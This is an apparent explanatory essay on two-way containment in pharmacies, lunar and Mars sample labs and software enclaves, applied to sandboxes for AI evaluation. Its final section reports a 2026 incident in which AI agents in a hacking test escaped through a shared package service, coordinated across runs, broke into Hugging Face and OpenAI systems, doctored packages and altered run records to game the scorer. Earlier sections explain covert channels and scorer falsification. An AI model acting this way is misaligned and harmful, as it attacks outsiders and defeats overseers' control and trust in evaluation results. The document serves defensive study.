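The nested layout is older than USP 800. *USP 797 and the NIOSH Alert*, from ACCC, an association of cancer centres, describes a proposed 2006 revision of USP 797 that kept the drug room's pressure at least 0.01 inches of water below that of a positive-pressure ante-room. The version of USP 797 in force in 2020 still let pharmacies that prepared few hazardous drugs do without the low-pressure room if they used two layers of containment, such as a sealed drug-transfer device inside a biosafety cabinet.

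USP 800 also allows a cheaper layout with no clean ante-room. The cabinet stands in a single low-pressure room with 12 air changes an hour and no cleanliness class. The low pressure still keeps escaped drug inside, but it also draws in ordinary air, so pharmacists must give the sterile drugs they make there a use-by time of 12 hours or less. *Lowering the High Cost of USP 800 Compliance*, in JHOP, a journal for cancer pharmacists, identifies ventilation as a major part of the building cost but warns that this layout won't suit a pharmacy that prepares drugs further ahead.

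The full layout also makes daily work harder. The drug room must stay at low pressure even when nobody is using it. If the cabinet loses power, staff must stop work at once, and after power returns they must clean the cabinet and wait before starting again. A pharmacist who prepares an ordinary drug in the same cabinet must wrap it and label it for handling with protective equipment, because it may carry residue from the hazardous drugs.

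Air pressure does little to stop drug residue from spreading on surfaces. USP notes that drug containers may arrive with residue on the outside, and it forbids staff to unpack cancer drugs in a positive-pressure area. *Evaluation of long-term data on surface contamination by antineoplastic drugs in pharmacies* found frequent contamination in hoods and isolators, though contamination declined over time as pharmacies improved their handling.

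### Moon rocks in a vacuum

In 1969, NASA's Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston had to protect Earth from the Apollo samples, in case they carried living organisms, and also protect the samples from microbes in Houston, which could spoil the search for lunar ones. NASA had not planned for both from the start. According to the chronology in the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), the July 1964 design had a vacuum chamber but no quarantine.

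*Apollo Experience Report* (White, 1976) describes the chamber where staff opened the sample boxes, working through gloves in its wall. The pressure inside was about a billionth of normal air pressure. NASA chose a vacuum because nobody knew what the rocks would be like, and a vacuum seemed the best way to keep them in their original condition. The vacuum also suited quarantine, since any leak would run inwards.

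But negative pressure did not protect the lunar samples from contamination on Earth, according to *Evolution of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory to Astromaterial Sample Curation Facility* (Allton, 2016), a history by a NASA sample curator. Leaks brought laboratory contaminants into the vacuum system, where they could reach the rocks. The chemicals that staff used to kill possible lunar organisms also threatened the samples' purity.

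The gloves had to withstand full atmospheric pressure, more than 10,000 times the largest pressure difference that USP 800 allows between a drug room and its neighbours. Each had a strong inner glove and a thin rubber overglove, and a pump drew air from the gap between them to slow leaks into the chamber and keep the overglove from ballooning. The work was so tiring that operators usually swapped after about 15 minutes.

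Rehearsals gave plenty of warning. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo lunar missions, a ten-day exercise exposed 82 faults in the laboratory's equipment, many affecting the vacuum system. In a longer rehearsal in March 1969, the vacuum chamber became contaminated.

New overgloves for Apollo 11 arrived two weeks before launch, too late for proper testing, and started to disintegrate when operators first handled the sample container. The operators taped replacements over them, but these developed holes too. Five days after the first box of samples arrived, the right thumb of the inner glove gave way and air burst into the chamber.

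To change the glove safely, staff first heat-sterilised the vacuum complex, except for a storage unit that they could seal off. This also heated the lunar samples in the chamber. White elsewhere describes such temperatures as damaging to samples, so the measure that protected Earth would have damaged the samples.

Another inner glove failed during Apollo 12, the day after sample processing began. The pressure in the chamber rose to at least 1,729 pascals, nearly 2% of normal air pressure, and 70% of the rocks in that container were exposed to it. This time the overgloves stayed intact, though they didn't keep the vacuum. Staff reasoned that no lunar material had reached the gap between the gloves, so they replaced the inner ones without heating anything, which made the repair much less destructive.

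A week later the overgloves began to split, and staff removed them under vacuum to inspect the inner gloves. They found another inner glove failing, but lunar material could now reach the gap. They therefore moved the samples into storage and sealed a temporary chamber over the glove ports. An operator used the chamber's own gloves to replace the faulty assembly. Staff sterilised the chamber with acid before removing it.

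White concluded that the emergency precautions had kept the glove failures from compromising the quarantine barrier. The National Research Council judged the quarantine as a whole a failure, arguing that any deadly microbes in the samples would have infected Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. The two judgements are compatible because White's covered only the glove failures. There were also lapses in the Pacific, where the spacecraft splashed down, and many other breaches in Houston that staff didn't report. Many of the staff thought the Moon was obviously sterile, and they saw little point in strict rules after the lapses in the Pacific. DT Next's *Cosmic luck* reports archival research by Dagomar Degroot, who found that NASA officials knew the quarantine probably wouldn't work if there were dangerous lunar organisms.

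From Apollo 14 onwards, NASA no longer required samples to be processed in a vacuum. From 1970 it used gloveboxes filled with nitrogen at higher pressure than the room. If one leaks, clean nitrogen flows out instead of room air flowing in. This protects the rock but loses the inward flow that had helped with quarantine.

### Two walls for Mars rocks

Samples from Mars again need both protections, since they might hold signs of life. The Open University's *Introduction to Planetary Protection* explains that contamination from Earth can lead scientists to mistake an organism from Earth for a Martian one, or can hide evidence of life from Mars.

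No samples are on their way from Mars yet. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* that NASA ended its earlier return mission in 2025 over cost and will begin a year-long study of alternatives in January 2027, while China plans to launch a mission in 2028 and bring samples back in 2031.

Engineers have worked on the enclosure for much longer. *A Testbed for the Mars Returned Sample Handling Facility* (2001) compared a double-walled design with a conventional maximum-containment laboratory. NASA then expected the samples to arrive in 2014.

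Vrublevskis, Berthoud and colleagues (2016), in *Double Walled Isolator (DWI) System for a Mars Sample Receiving Facility (MSRF)*, start from the premise that ordinary isolators always leak or are prone to leaking. A single-walled isolator can protect the outside with negative pressure or the inside with positive pressure, but they say "you cannot confidently do both". Their double-walled design keeps the samples at 100 pascals below laboratory pressure and fills the gap between the walls with filtered, dry, inert gas at 50 pascals above laboratory pressure.

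If the inner wall leaks, a pressure difference of 150 pascals pushes clean gas from the gap towards the samples. If the outer wall leaks, a difference of 50 pascals pushes clean gas from the gap into the laboratory. A Martian particle would have to move against the flow through the inner wall before it could reach the outer one, and a particle from the laboratory would have to move against the flow through the outer wall to enter the gap.

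The second wall would not be enough to protect the sample without the higher pressure in the gap. If the gap were below laboratory pressure, a leak in the outer wall would draw in room air, which could then reach the sample through a leak in the inner wall. Nested AI sandboxes have the same weakness if both layers only stop the system from getting out, because interference could still get in.

The supply of clean gas is therefore essential. If it failed and both walls leaked, the sample chamber would still be at lower pressure than the laboratory, so air would flow inwards and contaminate the rock. Containment would be maintained at the expense of the sample's cleanliness, as in a Class III cabinet when a glove tears. The laboratory would also be at lower pressure than the outdoors, as another layer of containment.

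The gap in a double-walled isolator serves the same purpose as the pharmacy's ante-room. But pharmacy staff walk through the ante-room, and any drug they carry in on their clothes may drift out to the corridor with the air. Nobody has to enter the gap, so its gas should be easier to keep clean.

People can't easily reach the samples either. An operator's gloves would need two layers and would have to pass through both walls. *Description of European Space Agency (ESA) Remote Manipulator (RM) System Breadboard* (2018) proposes a remote-controlled manipulator that lets the operator feel what it touches. Vrublevskis and colleagues also replace windows with cameras, but the robots and cameras still need power and data connections through the walls.

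Moving a sample out without breaking either barrier is harder still. In one of their transfer designs, the sample travels in a small container inside a larger one. The steps for bringing a sample in are:

1. An operator places the outer container in a first chamber, which clean gas then flushes and brings back up to pressure.
2. The operator docks it to a door, takes the inner container out on the other side, in a second chamber, and docks that to a door in the isolator.
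3. A robot inside the isolator opens this last door and removes the sample.

The transfer unit weighs 14 kilograms and is half a metre long, but the space in the inner container is only 9 centimetres across, so tools and larger equipment may need a separate route.

Such an isolator is also expensive to build. Cleanroom Technology's *Space Park Leicester to develop ultra-clean isolator for extra-terrestrial sample analysis* (2025) reports on a €5 million European Space Agency project to design, build and test one. Space Park Leicester's *Leicester experts investigate ways scientists can safely collect extra-terrestrial samples* describes the pressure between the walls as a third barrier at critical points, in addition to the walls.

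This is in some tension with the National Research Council's advice after Apollo to keep a Mars facility as simple as its two protective jobs allow. The council traced many of the lunar laboratory's worst problems to the vacuum chamber and its gloves, and concluded that the vacuum had not particularly benefited the samples. The second wall is easier to justify than the vacuum because it directly serves both protections. Since a plain closed box doesn't leak, Vrublevskis and colleagues put double walls only around joints and the places where something passes through.

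## Two-way sandboxes in computing: protecting the host from the program and the program from the host

Cloud companies rent out machines and run whatever programs their customers send. The company, as host, needs protection from those programs because one may be malicious. The customer may also need protection from the host, because a dishonest employee or an intruder who controls the machine could read the program's data or change its results. Computer scientists have designed software enclosures intended to meet both needs.

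### Sandboxes and enclaves

An ordinary sandbox protects the host from the program but not the program from the host, much as a Class I biosafety cabinet protects the room but not the work inside it. The operating system controls the machine's memory, files and network. It limits what the program can reach, but nothing limits what it can do to the program.

An enclave protects a program from its host by keeping it in a hardware-protected area of the computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the processor encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to memory, and signals a fault if it finds the data changed when it reads it back. The trust assumptions are the reverse of a sandbox's, because the customer trusts the processor and the code in the enclave but assumes that the operating system may be hostile.

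Baumann, Peinado and Hunt, in *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven*, call protecting a program from its host "essentially the inverse of sandboxing". Their system runs ordinary Windows server programs in an enclave. It was meant to make cloud customers about as secure as if they kept their own machine in a locked cage in someone else's building. The building's owner can cut the power but can't get at the machine. Likewise, a host can stop a program in Haven or deny it memory. That would ruin an evaluation run without falsifying it, and the evaluator could repeat the run.

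Haven also protects the host, by putting the enclave inside a container that restricts the program. The layers resemble the double-walled isolator for Mars rocks, but a program has to exchange far more with the outside than a rock does, because it can't open a file or send a message without the operating system's help. Haven's container allows 40 kinds of request from the program to the host and three from the host to the program, and an attacker on either side can try to misuse these requests.

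### How MiniBox works

Li, McCune and colleagues (2014) presented MiniBox as the first two-way sandbox for x86 native code, which is compiled to run directly on the processors in most PCs and servers. They wrote a separate threat model for each direction.

To protect the application, they assumed that the attacker controls the operating system. The attacker may try to read or change the application's memory, tamper with its code before it starts, or give false answers to its requests. They did not cover denial of service or side channels (clues, such as timing, that let an observer infer secrets).

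To protect the operating system, they assumed the application was hostile. It might try to break out of its memory area, read other users' files, or send the operating system deliberately malformed requests.

Simply putting an existing sandbox and an application together in protected memory would not achieve both aims. The sandbox is complex, so a malicious application might exploit a bug in it and go on to attack the operating system. The operating system could still harm the application with false answers. Li and colleagues therefore took an existing sandbox, Google's Native Client, and split it in two. One part runs beside the application in isolated memory and the other runs outside. Beneath everything is a hypervisor, a small layer of software that controls the memory of both sides. A request then goes through these steps:

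1. Before the application starts, a loader places it in the isolated memory. The hypervisor records a fingerprint of the code, so the customer can detect tampering.
2. When the application makes a request, the inner part of the sandbox sorts it. If a false answer could be dangerous, as with requests about memory or the order in which tasks run, the inner part handles the request itself.
3. Other requests, such as reading an ordinary file, go to the hypervisor, which copies them to a buffer outside. The application can't choose where the copy goes, and the hypervisor limits its size, so the application can't use it to overwrite anything important.
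4. The outer part of the sandbox checks the request and passes it to the operating system only if the application has permission.
5. The hypervisor copies the answer back to the place that the inner part specified at the start. Malicious code outside can't redirect it.

### False answers from the operating system

Step 2 guards against an Iago attack, named after the character who ruins Othello with lies. For example, when a program asks for more memory, a hostile operating system might reply with the address of memory the program is already using. If the program uses that address without checking it, it overwrites its own records, perhaps including the address of the instruction it should run next. The operating system can therefore corrupt the protected memory without ever touching it.

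MiniBox has to get new memory from the operating system, so the hypervisor checks each new page before adding it to the isolated area. It protects the application by confirming that the page isn't already part of that area, and it protects the operating system by confirming that the page is ordinary program memory and not the operating system's own. It also wipes pages when they enter or leave the area, so that neither side can read the other's leftover data.

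A scorer in an AI evaluation can be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. If it runs on the machine where the model has been working and uses that machine to check whether a file exists or a test passed, a model that has taken control of the machine can falsify the result. Protecting the scorer's code from changes would not prevent this.

MiniBox doesn't protect an application from every false input. Li and colleagues say that an attacker may still compromise the application through malicious data that it accepts from outside. They also assume that the application has no memory bugs and that its developer has avoided insecure designs, such as generating "random" numbers from a value that the operating system supplies. MiniBox does let the application protect its files by encrypting them and storing a fingerprint of their contents. The operating system can then hold the files but can't read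 them or change them unnoticed. An evaluator could use the same method to store a run's log on an untrusted machine.

The extra protection barely slows a program that mostly computes. Compared with Native Client alone, MiniBox added less than 1% to the running time of two such programs, one of which simulated a search for an encryption key. Network traffic was about 10% slower, and setting up an encrypted connection took about 15% longer, mainly because each crossing of the boundary takes time. The slowdown would be somewhat larger compared with plain Linux, because Native Client itself slows programs down, by less than 5% on average in earlier tests.

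Both protections depend on the hypervisor, much as both protections in a Class II cabinet depend on the front grille. The hypervisor has about 15,000 lines of code, which is small for such software, but Li and colleagues still had to assume it had no vulnerabilities. A single serious bug in it could defeat both protections.

### When the enclave hides the danger

Intel designed SGX to protect trusted code, which runs in an enclave, from an untrusted machine, but SGX doesn't protect the program that hosts the enclave. The host program can't read the enclave's memory, but the enclave can read and write all of the host program's memory. The enclave can also set which of the host program's instructions runs next when it returns control.

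Malicious software can hide inside an enclave. In *SGXJail*, Weiser, Mayr and colleagues describe an attacker who distributes a harmless-looking enclave, perhaps as a browser plug-in, and has it load the harmful part later. Antivirus software would find nothing before installation and can't inspect the enclave while it runs. Letting it look inside would defeat the purpose of the enclave.

SGXJail restrains the enclave without looking inside it. It moves the enclave into a separate process with its own memory and lets it exchange data with the main program only through a small shared area. A filter blocks all requests from that process to the operating system except those to coordinate the data exchange or shut down, so an enclave that takes over its process can do little with it.

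Weiser and colleagues measured no slowdown from SGXJail while an enclave ran without making outside calls. With 10,000 outside calls for each second of work in the enclave, the slowdown was below 3%, and with 100,000 it was below 20%. Existing enclaves work unmodified as long as they keep to their declared interface. But if the main program gives the enclave a function that opens any file on the machine, SGXJail won't stop the enclave from using it.

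*Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that avoids the separate process. It uses a processor feature to lock groups of memory pages and a debugging feature to check where the enclave returns control. The average overhead was 0.84% for a machine-learning service, 1.26% for a database and 3.98% for a web server. The design has to put inspection code inside the enclave to stop the enclave from unlocking the pages, and it doesn't cover Iago attacks.

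*Stockade* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2021) proposes changing the processor so that enclaves can't read, write or run anything outside their own memory, or hand control directly to outside code. Every request to the operating system goes through a separate monitor enclave, which neither side can alter. The monitor checks the program's requests against an agreed list and checks the operating system's responses for known Iago attacks. It can also keep a record of file and network use that both the customer and the cloud company can trust.

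No such processor existed, so Park and colleagues used emulation. A database took 1.49 times as long as in an ordinary SGX enclave, while a machine-learning service ran within 3% of its usual speed. They reported that the database took 1.83 times as long under SGXJail, but they measured an imitation built with another tool because they believed SGXJail's code wasn't public. Weiser and colleagues had published a link to the code, and their own results suggest a smaller slowdown. The design's speed advantage over SGXJail is therefore uncertain.

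Separate compartments could provide the internal boundaries that Babcock and colleagues wanted. Evaluators could put the model's tools in one compartment and the scorer in another, with a monitor keeping the record. However, the designers tested these systems with databases and web servers, not with AI agents trying to escape.

### Why one ranking can't protect both sides

All these designs need a trusted component in the middle, whether a hypervisor, a filter or a monitor. The rules K. J. Biba proposed in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force, help explain why. Military computer security had concentrated on who could see information, and Biba asked how to keep the information and programs sound.

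In Biba's sense, a system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a defined code of behaviour. Every active program (a subject) and every store of information (an object) has an integrity level. In the strictest version of the rules, a subject may observe only objects at its own level or higher, so that it doesn't act on unreliable information. It may modify only objects at its own level or lower, so that it can't spoil anything more reliable than itself. Writing *I* for the integrity level, *s* for a subject and *o* for an object:

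*s* may observe *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*)

*s* may modify *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*)

Under both rules, influence can pass from higher levels to lower ones but never upwards. MITRE defines observing and modifying broadly. Running a piece of code counts as observing it, and asking another program to do something counts as modifying that program, because the request changes what it does next.

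Let *W* be the world outside a sandbox and *E* the evaluation inside, including the model. To protect the world, evaluators must rank *W* above *E*, which stops the model from influencing anything outside. To protect the evaluation, they must rank *E* above *W*, which stops the outside from influencing the test. They can't do both. If the levels are numbers, at least one of *I*(*W*) ≤ *I*(*E*) and *I*(*E*) ≤ *I*(*W*) must be true. The first lets the evaluation influence the world, and the second lets the world influence the evaluation.

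But if the levels aren't numbers, two of them can be unranked relative to each other. For example, two departments of a company may both rank below the director without either ranking above the other. If the world and the evaluation are unranked in this way, both inequalities are false and the rules block influence in both directions.

| Ranking | Can the model influence the world? | Can the world influence the evaluation? |
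|---|---|---|
| World above evaluation | No | Yes |
| Evaluation above world | Yes | No |
| Equal | Yes | Yes |
| Neither ranked above the other | No | No |

Air pressures, like numbers, can always be ranked, so the pharmacy and the Mars isolator each need a third space at a higher pressure than the other two.

A software component that ranks above both sides can do something similar, such as setting a task in the sandbox before a run, but it can't pass messages between the sides. To carry a message from *E* to *W*, a relay *M* must observe *E*, which requires *I*(*M*) ≤ *I*(*E*), and modify *W*, which requires *I*(*W*) ≤ *I*(*M*). Together these give *I*(*W*) ≤ *I*(*E*), which protecting the world rules out. The same argument applies to messages going in.

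A sandbox fully protects both sides only if neither can influence the other, which would make the evaluation useless. Even the score influences the world, because people use it to decide whether to release a model. Every useful channel is therefore an exception to the isolation rules, and someone has to vouch for its safety in both directions. This applies even to a channel meant only for results, because both sides can usually reach the software that carries them. That software has to resist attacks by the model from inside and changes to the score from outside.

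Biba's rules are stricter than evaluators need. They treat a single digit and a complete program as the same kind of influence, but a real filter can let the digit through and block the program. The rules show where evaluators need a trusted filter, but not how to build a good one.

### A package download

Suppose a model in a hacking test needs a software package to scan a network. It sends a request to a package service on the internet, receives the package and runs it.

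A download needs an outgoing request and an incoming package, and either ranking blocks one of them. If the world ranks above the evaluation, the package may come in but the request may not go out. That ban is reasonable because the model might use the request to attack the package service. But under this ranking, an anonymous stranger's upload also counts as more reliable than the test. If the evaluation ranks higher, the request is allowed and the package is blocked. The package might contain the answer to the task, or hidden code that alters the log. MITRE's report describes a similar threat, in which one system foists a malicious subroutine on another, and compares such indirect attacks to poison in food.

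Evaluators can avoid package downloads during a run by choosing and inspecting the packages, fixing their versions, and copying them into the sandbox beforehand. People the evaluators trust have then vetted the packages, and the model sends no requests for them. Runs are also easier to compare because the packages can't change from one run to the next. However, the model may need something nobody thought to include, and a failure for that reason is weak evidence about its ability.

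The alternative is a live package service between the sandbox and the internet. This is more convenient, but the service has to withstand anything the model sends and reject bad packages from outside. A shared package service failed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026.

Evaluators could also let the model download anything and draw a weaker conclusion from the result. Under the weakest-evidence rule in *AI Sandboxes*, they might still conclude that the model can complete the task with internet access, but not that it could do so unaided.

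### Keeping secrets

Biba's rules concern influence, so secrecy needs separate protection. Anyone can read a digitally signed public log, but nobody can change it unnoticed. If an encrypted log is stored on a stranger's machine, the stranger can't read it but can delete it.

The military secrecy rules are the reverse of Biba's. A subject may read information at its own secrecy level or lower, and may write only at its own level or higher, so that secrets never reach people without clearance.

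In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to any program except the one that called it. Blocking access to files and the network isn't enough. A tax program could calculate a customer's tax correctly and still encode the customer's income in the amount of its bill. It could also use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication, such as making the machine busy and then idle in a pattern that another program can detect.

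The package service has the same problem. Suppose it offers 1,024 harmless packages and the model may request any of them. Each request can then carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information to anyone who can see it. The model could leak a 256-bit secret key in 26 requests, even if every request passed a filter that looks for attacks.

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) addresses a difficult version of the confinement problem. In one example, a customer sends genetic data to a health company, which uses another company's machine-learning service to predict diseases. The customer trusts neither company's program nor the machines the programs run on, and a program and its machine may work together to steal the data.

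Ryoan puts each program in a sandbox and puts the sandbox in an enclave. The enclave keeps the operating system from reading the data, and the sandbox keeps the program from passing it to the operating system. Once the program has received the customer's data, it can't make requests to the operating system, because even the number and size of its requests could encode the data. Instead, it works with files held in the enclave's memory. Ryoan also pads or cuts the program's output to a length that depends only on the length of the input.

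After each piece of work, Ryoan resets the program to its state before it received the data, so an email filter can't keep a password from one message and leak it while handling the next. Evaluators need the same kind of reset to stop one run from affecting another. Restarting the program each time can be slow. Ryoan's virus scanner took about 24 seconds to load and about an eighth of a second to check an email, so Hunt and colleagues saved a clean copy of its memory and restored that instead.

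The time a program takes can still leak information. If it can finish after any of *n* intervals, its choice of interval can leak up to log₂ *n* bits, so eight intervals can leak up to three bits. Making every piece of work take the same time would close this channel, but the prototype didn't support that. Ryoan also doesn't stop leaks through the processor's behaviour, such as its use of memory caches.

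Ryoan's secrecy protections slowed programs much more than MiniBox's two-way protection did. Image recognition took 27% longer in Ryoan than directly on Linux, email filtering took 48% longer and translation took 91% longer. The health analysis took 419% longer, or about five times as long, because each record needed only about a millisecond of processing and fixed overhead took up most of the running time. These figures are partly estimates, since Hunt and colleagues had to simulate processor features that weren't yet available.

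Ryoan suits a model that answers one question at a time. It would not suit a hacking test in which the model has to try a command, see the result and try another, because a program in Ryoan can't communicate with anything outside until it has finished.

An evaluator with secret test questions is in much the same position as Ryoan's customer when the model belongs to someone else, and double-blind evaluation uses attested enclaves to deal with this. That makes four flows for an evaluator to control:

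| Flow | Example | Who or what suffers | One way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm out | The model attacks a stranger's server | The world | Block connections to outside machines |
| Interference in | A downloaded package contains the answer | The current result | Use packages that evaluators have checked beforehand |
| Secrets out | The model encodes a customer's password in its requests | The owner of the secret | Keep real secrets out of the sandbox |
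| Test questions out | The developer keeps a copy of the questions | Later results | Encrypt the questions outside the enclave |

A measure that blocks one flow may have no effect on another. For example, encrypting the questions doesn't stop the model from attacking a server, and checking packages doesn't stop the developer from copying the questions. One flow can also lead to another. If leaked questions appear online, a later model may learn the answers in training or find them during a test, which would interfere with its evaluation.

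## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: both protections failed through one shared service

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several AI models for hacking ability when some of them got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on the test. They got out through a package service like the one in the download example. The same service also let outside material into the test and carried messages between runs.

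On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the records of about 1,300 runs.

### Separate containers and a shared package service

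The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the model is given a weakness in a piece of software and has to turn it into a working attack and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left out the filters that stop its public models from carrying out dangerous hacking.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model of about the same size. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard problems and to work with other agents.

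Each run had its own container, an isolated software environment with a command line and other tools. The ExploitGym containers had no direct internet connection. But a model writing an attack may need to install software, so OpenAI gave the containers access to Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet, stored them and passed them to the containers. This reduced direct contact between the containers and the outside world and made installation more reliable.

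That is a reasonable way to contain a model, since one door is easier to guard than thousands. But the service had to do three things, and each had a use that OpenAI didn't intend:

| What the service did | Intended use | Unintended use |
|---|---|---|
| Connected to the internet | Fetching packages | A way out to other people's computers |
| Delivered files to the containers | Installing packages | A way in for answers and other outside material |
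| Kept one store for many runs | Reusing packages already downloaded | A link between runs |

Many runs also used the same login. Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could see what other runs had fetched. The agent could also leave its own files there.

The service was an exception to Biba's isolation rules in both directions, so both protections depended on it.

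The shared service also couldn't limit cross-contamination with a mostly one-way flow, as the shared passage at Porton Down does, because it had to send files into the containers. An agent could pick up anything another agent had managed to leave on the service.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The task was impossible because OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access. The agent tried to reach the files through the package service and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent couldn't get a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in the service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, partly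 by using information from the board.

In these cases, containment made the task impossible before the model did anything wrong. A task that assumes internet access can't be solved in a sealed container, and a model that keeps trying may then look for a way out. Evaluators who tighten a sandbox should therefore check that the tasks can still be solved inside it.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

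The agents' activity grew until the service crashed late on 4 July. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and built a new one. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the known weak points and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

These repairs dealt with the break-in and cleared the message board only as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response didn't know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. But for anyone relying on the scores, the board was at least as serious as the break-in, because runs of the same test had been exchanging information for at least a week.

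Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, that some of the signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI also went on testing the same research model after rebuilding the package service. The model had trained while the message board and the internet route were open, and training had rewarded some of its unauthorised communication. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea during the evaluation.

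### Six days in July

Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the open internet again, this time through a weakness in the rebuilt service that nobody had known about. Over the next six days, the containment breach and the evaluation corruption progressed together:

| July | Containment | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the open internet | Agents set up a new message board and ask for material about the tests |
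| 9 | Agents take over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company | Agents have a way to produce the correct flag for any task |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them | Agents ask for access to private datasets |
| 11 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's production machines | Agents download private datasets |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's network | Agents copy a large private file from CyberGym, a related test, into OpenAI's research environment |
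| 13 | Agents download Hugging Face's private code, and Hugging Face shuts them out | Agents regain administrator control of the package service |

Starting on 9 July, an agent also got the package service to store a doctored copy of some CyberGym software under the real software's trusted name. The agent was trying to get its own target to run the copy, which would have made the task easy. Any other run that requested the real software could also have received the copy, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

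In all, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took complete control of at least one. They obtained credentials for its cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to control across several clusters (groups of linked machines) in less than 13 hours. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services.

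Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. By then the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose.

OpenAI didn't know of its part in the attack either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, a security alert pointed to unusual use of the package service's accounts. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that the credentials had already been cancelled. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

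By then the agents had also attacked the evaluator. On 19 July, they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In laboratory terms, both personnel protection and environmental protection had failed. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products.

### Whether the agents wanted the answers

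Early accounts described the incident as a theft of answers. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported the same motive the next day.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of starting the main message board, the agents had used public material about the test to work out how to produce any flag. But the ExploitGym paper led them to expect that the scorer would also check the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. A correct flag was therefore no use to them unless they could make it look honestly earned. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other runs, or other clues about the scorer.

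This conclusion is based on 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. For about 60% of them, the main aim was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' run records. The motives often overlapped, since 97 agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or run records.

These numbers are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, did the sorting, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check it carefully. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading.

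The timing is better evidence, because agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flags. In its August account, OpenAI agrees that many of them continued because they were thinking about the scorer, though it still calls the search for solutions a primary cause.

OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

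Under either motive, the agents broke out to pass without doing the task, so the breakout was a means of corrupting the result. The result was already in danger before the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents had read a public paper and public code that gave them enough to make a pass meaningless. That reading harmed nobody, so an evaluator watching only for harm to outsiders might have ignored it.

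The second check would have made cheating harder, but only if the record the scorer read was reliable. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the run records that Wijk and colleagues examined, apparently only as small tests.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Agents with a hard task and plenty of time tended to run out of legitimate ideas and start probing the sandbox.

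Some of the 198 tasks may be possible but very difficult. Others probably have no solution, because the named weakness doesn't let an attacker reach the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of all ExploitGym tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible for this reason.

If that estimate is right and at least 270 tasks are impossible, OpenAI's figure implies that models still gave correct answers to about 70 of them. They may have used a different weakness in the same software or cheated, and a scorer that checked only the flag would have passed them either way. The estimate could also be too high. In any case, a correct flag in the records doesn't prove that a task has a legitimate solution.

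Impossible tasks therefore weaken both protections. They give a model a reason to attack the boundary, and they make a low score hard to interpret, because failing an impossible task provides no evidence about the model's ability. Removing them would help, but it isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness can lead to a working attack.

### When separate runs work together

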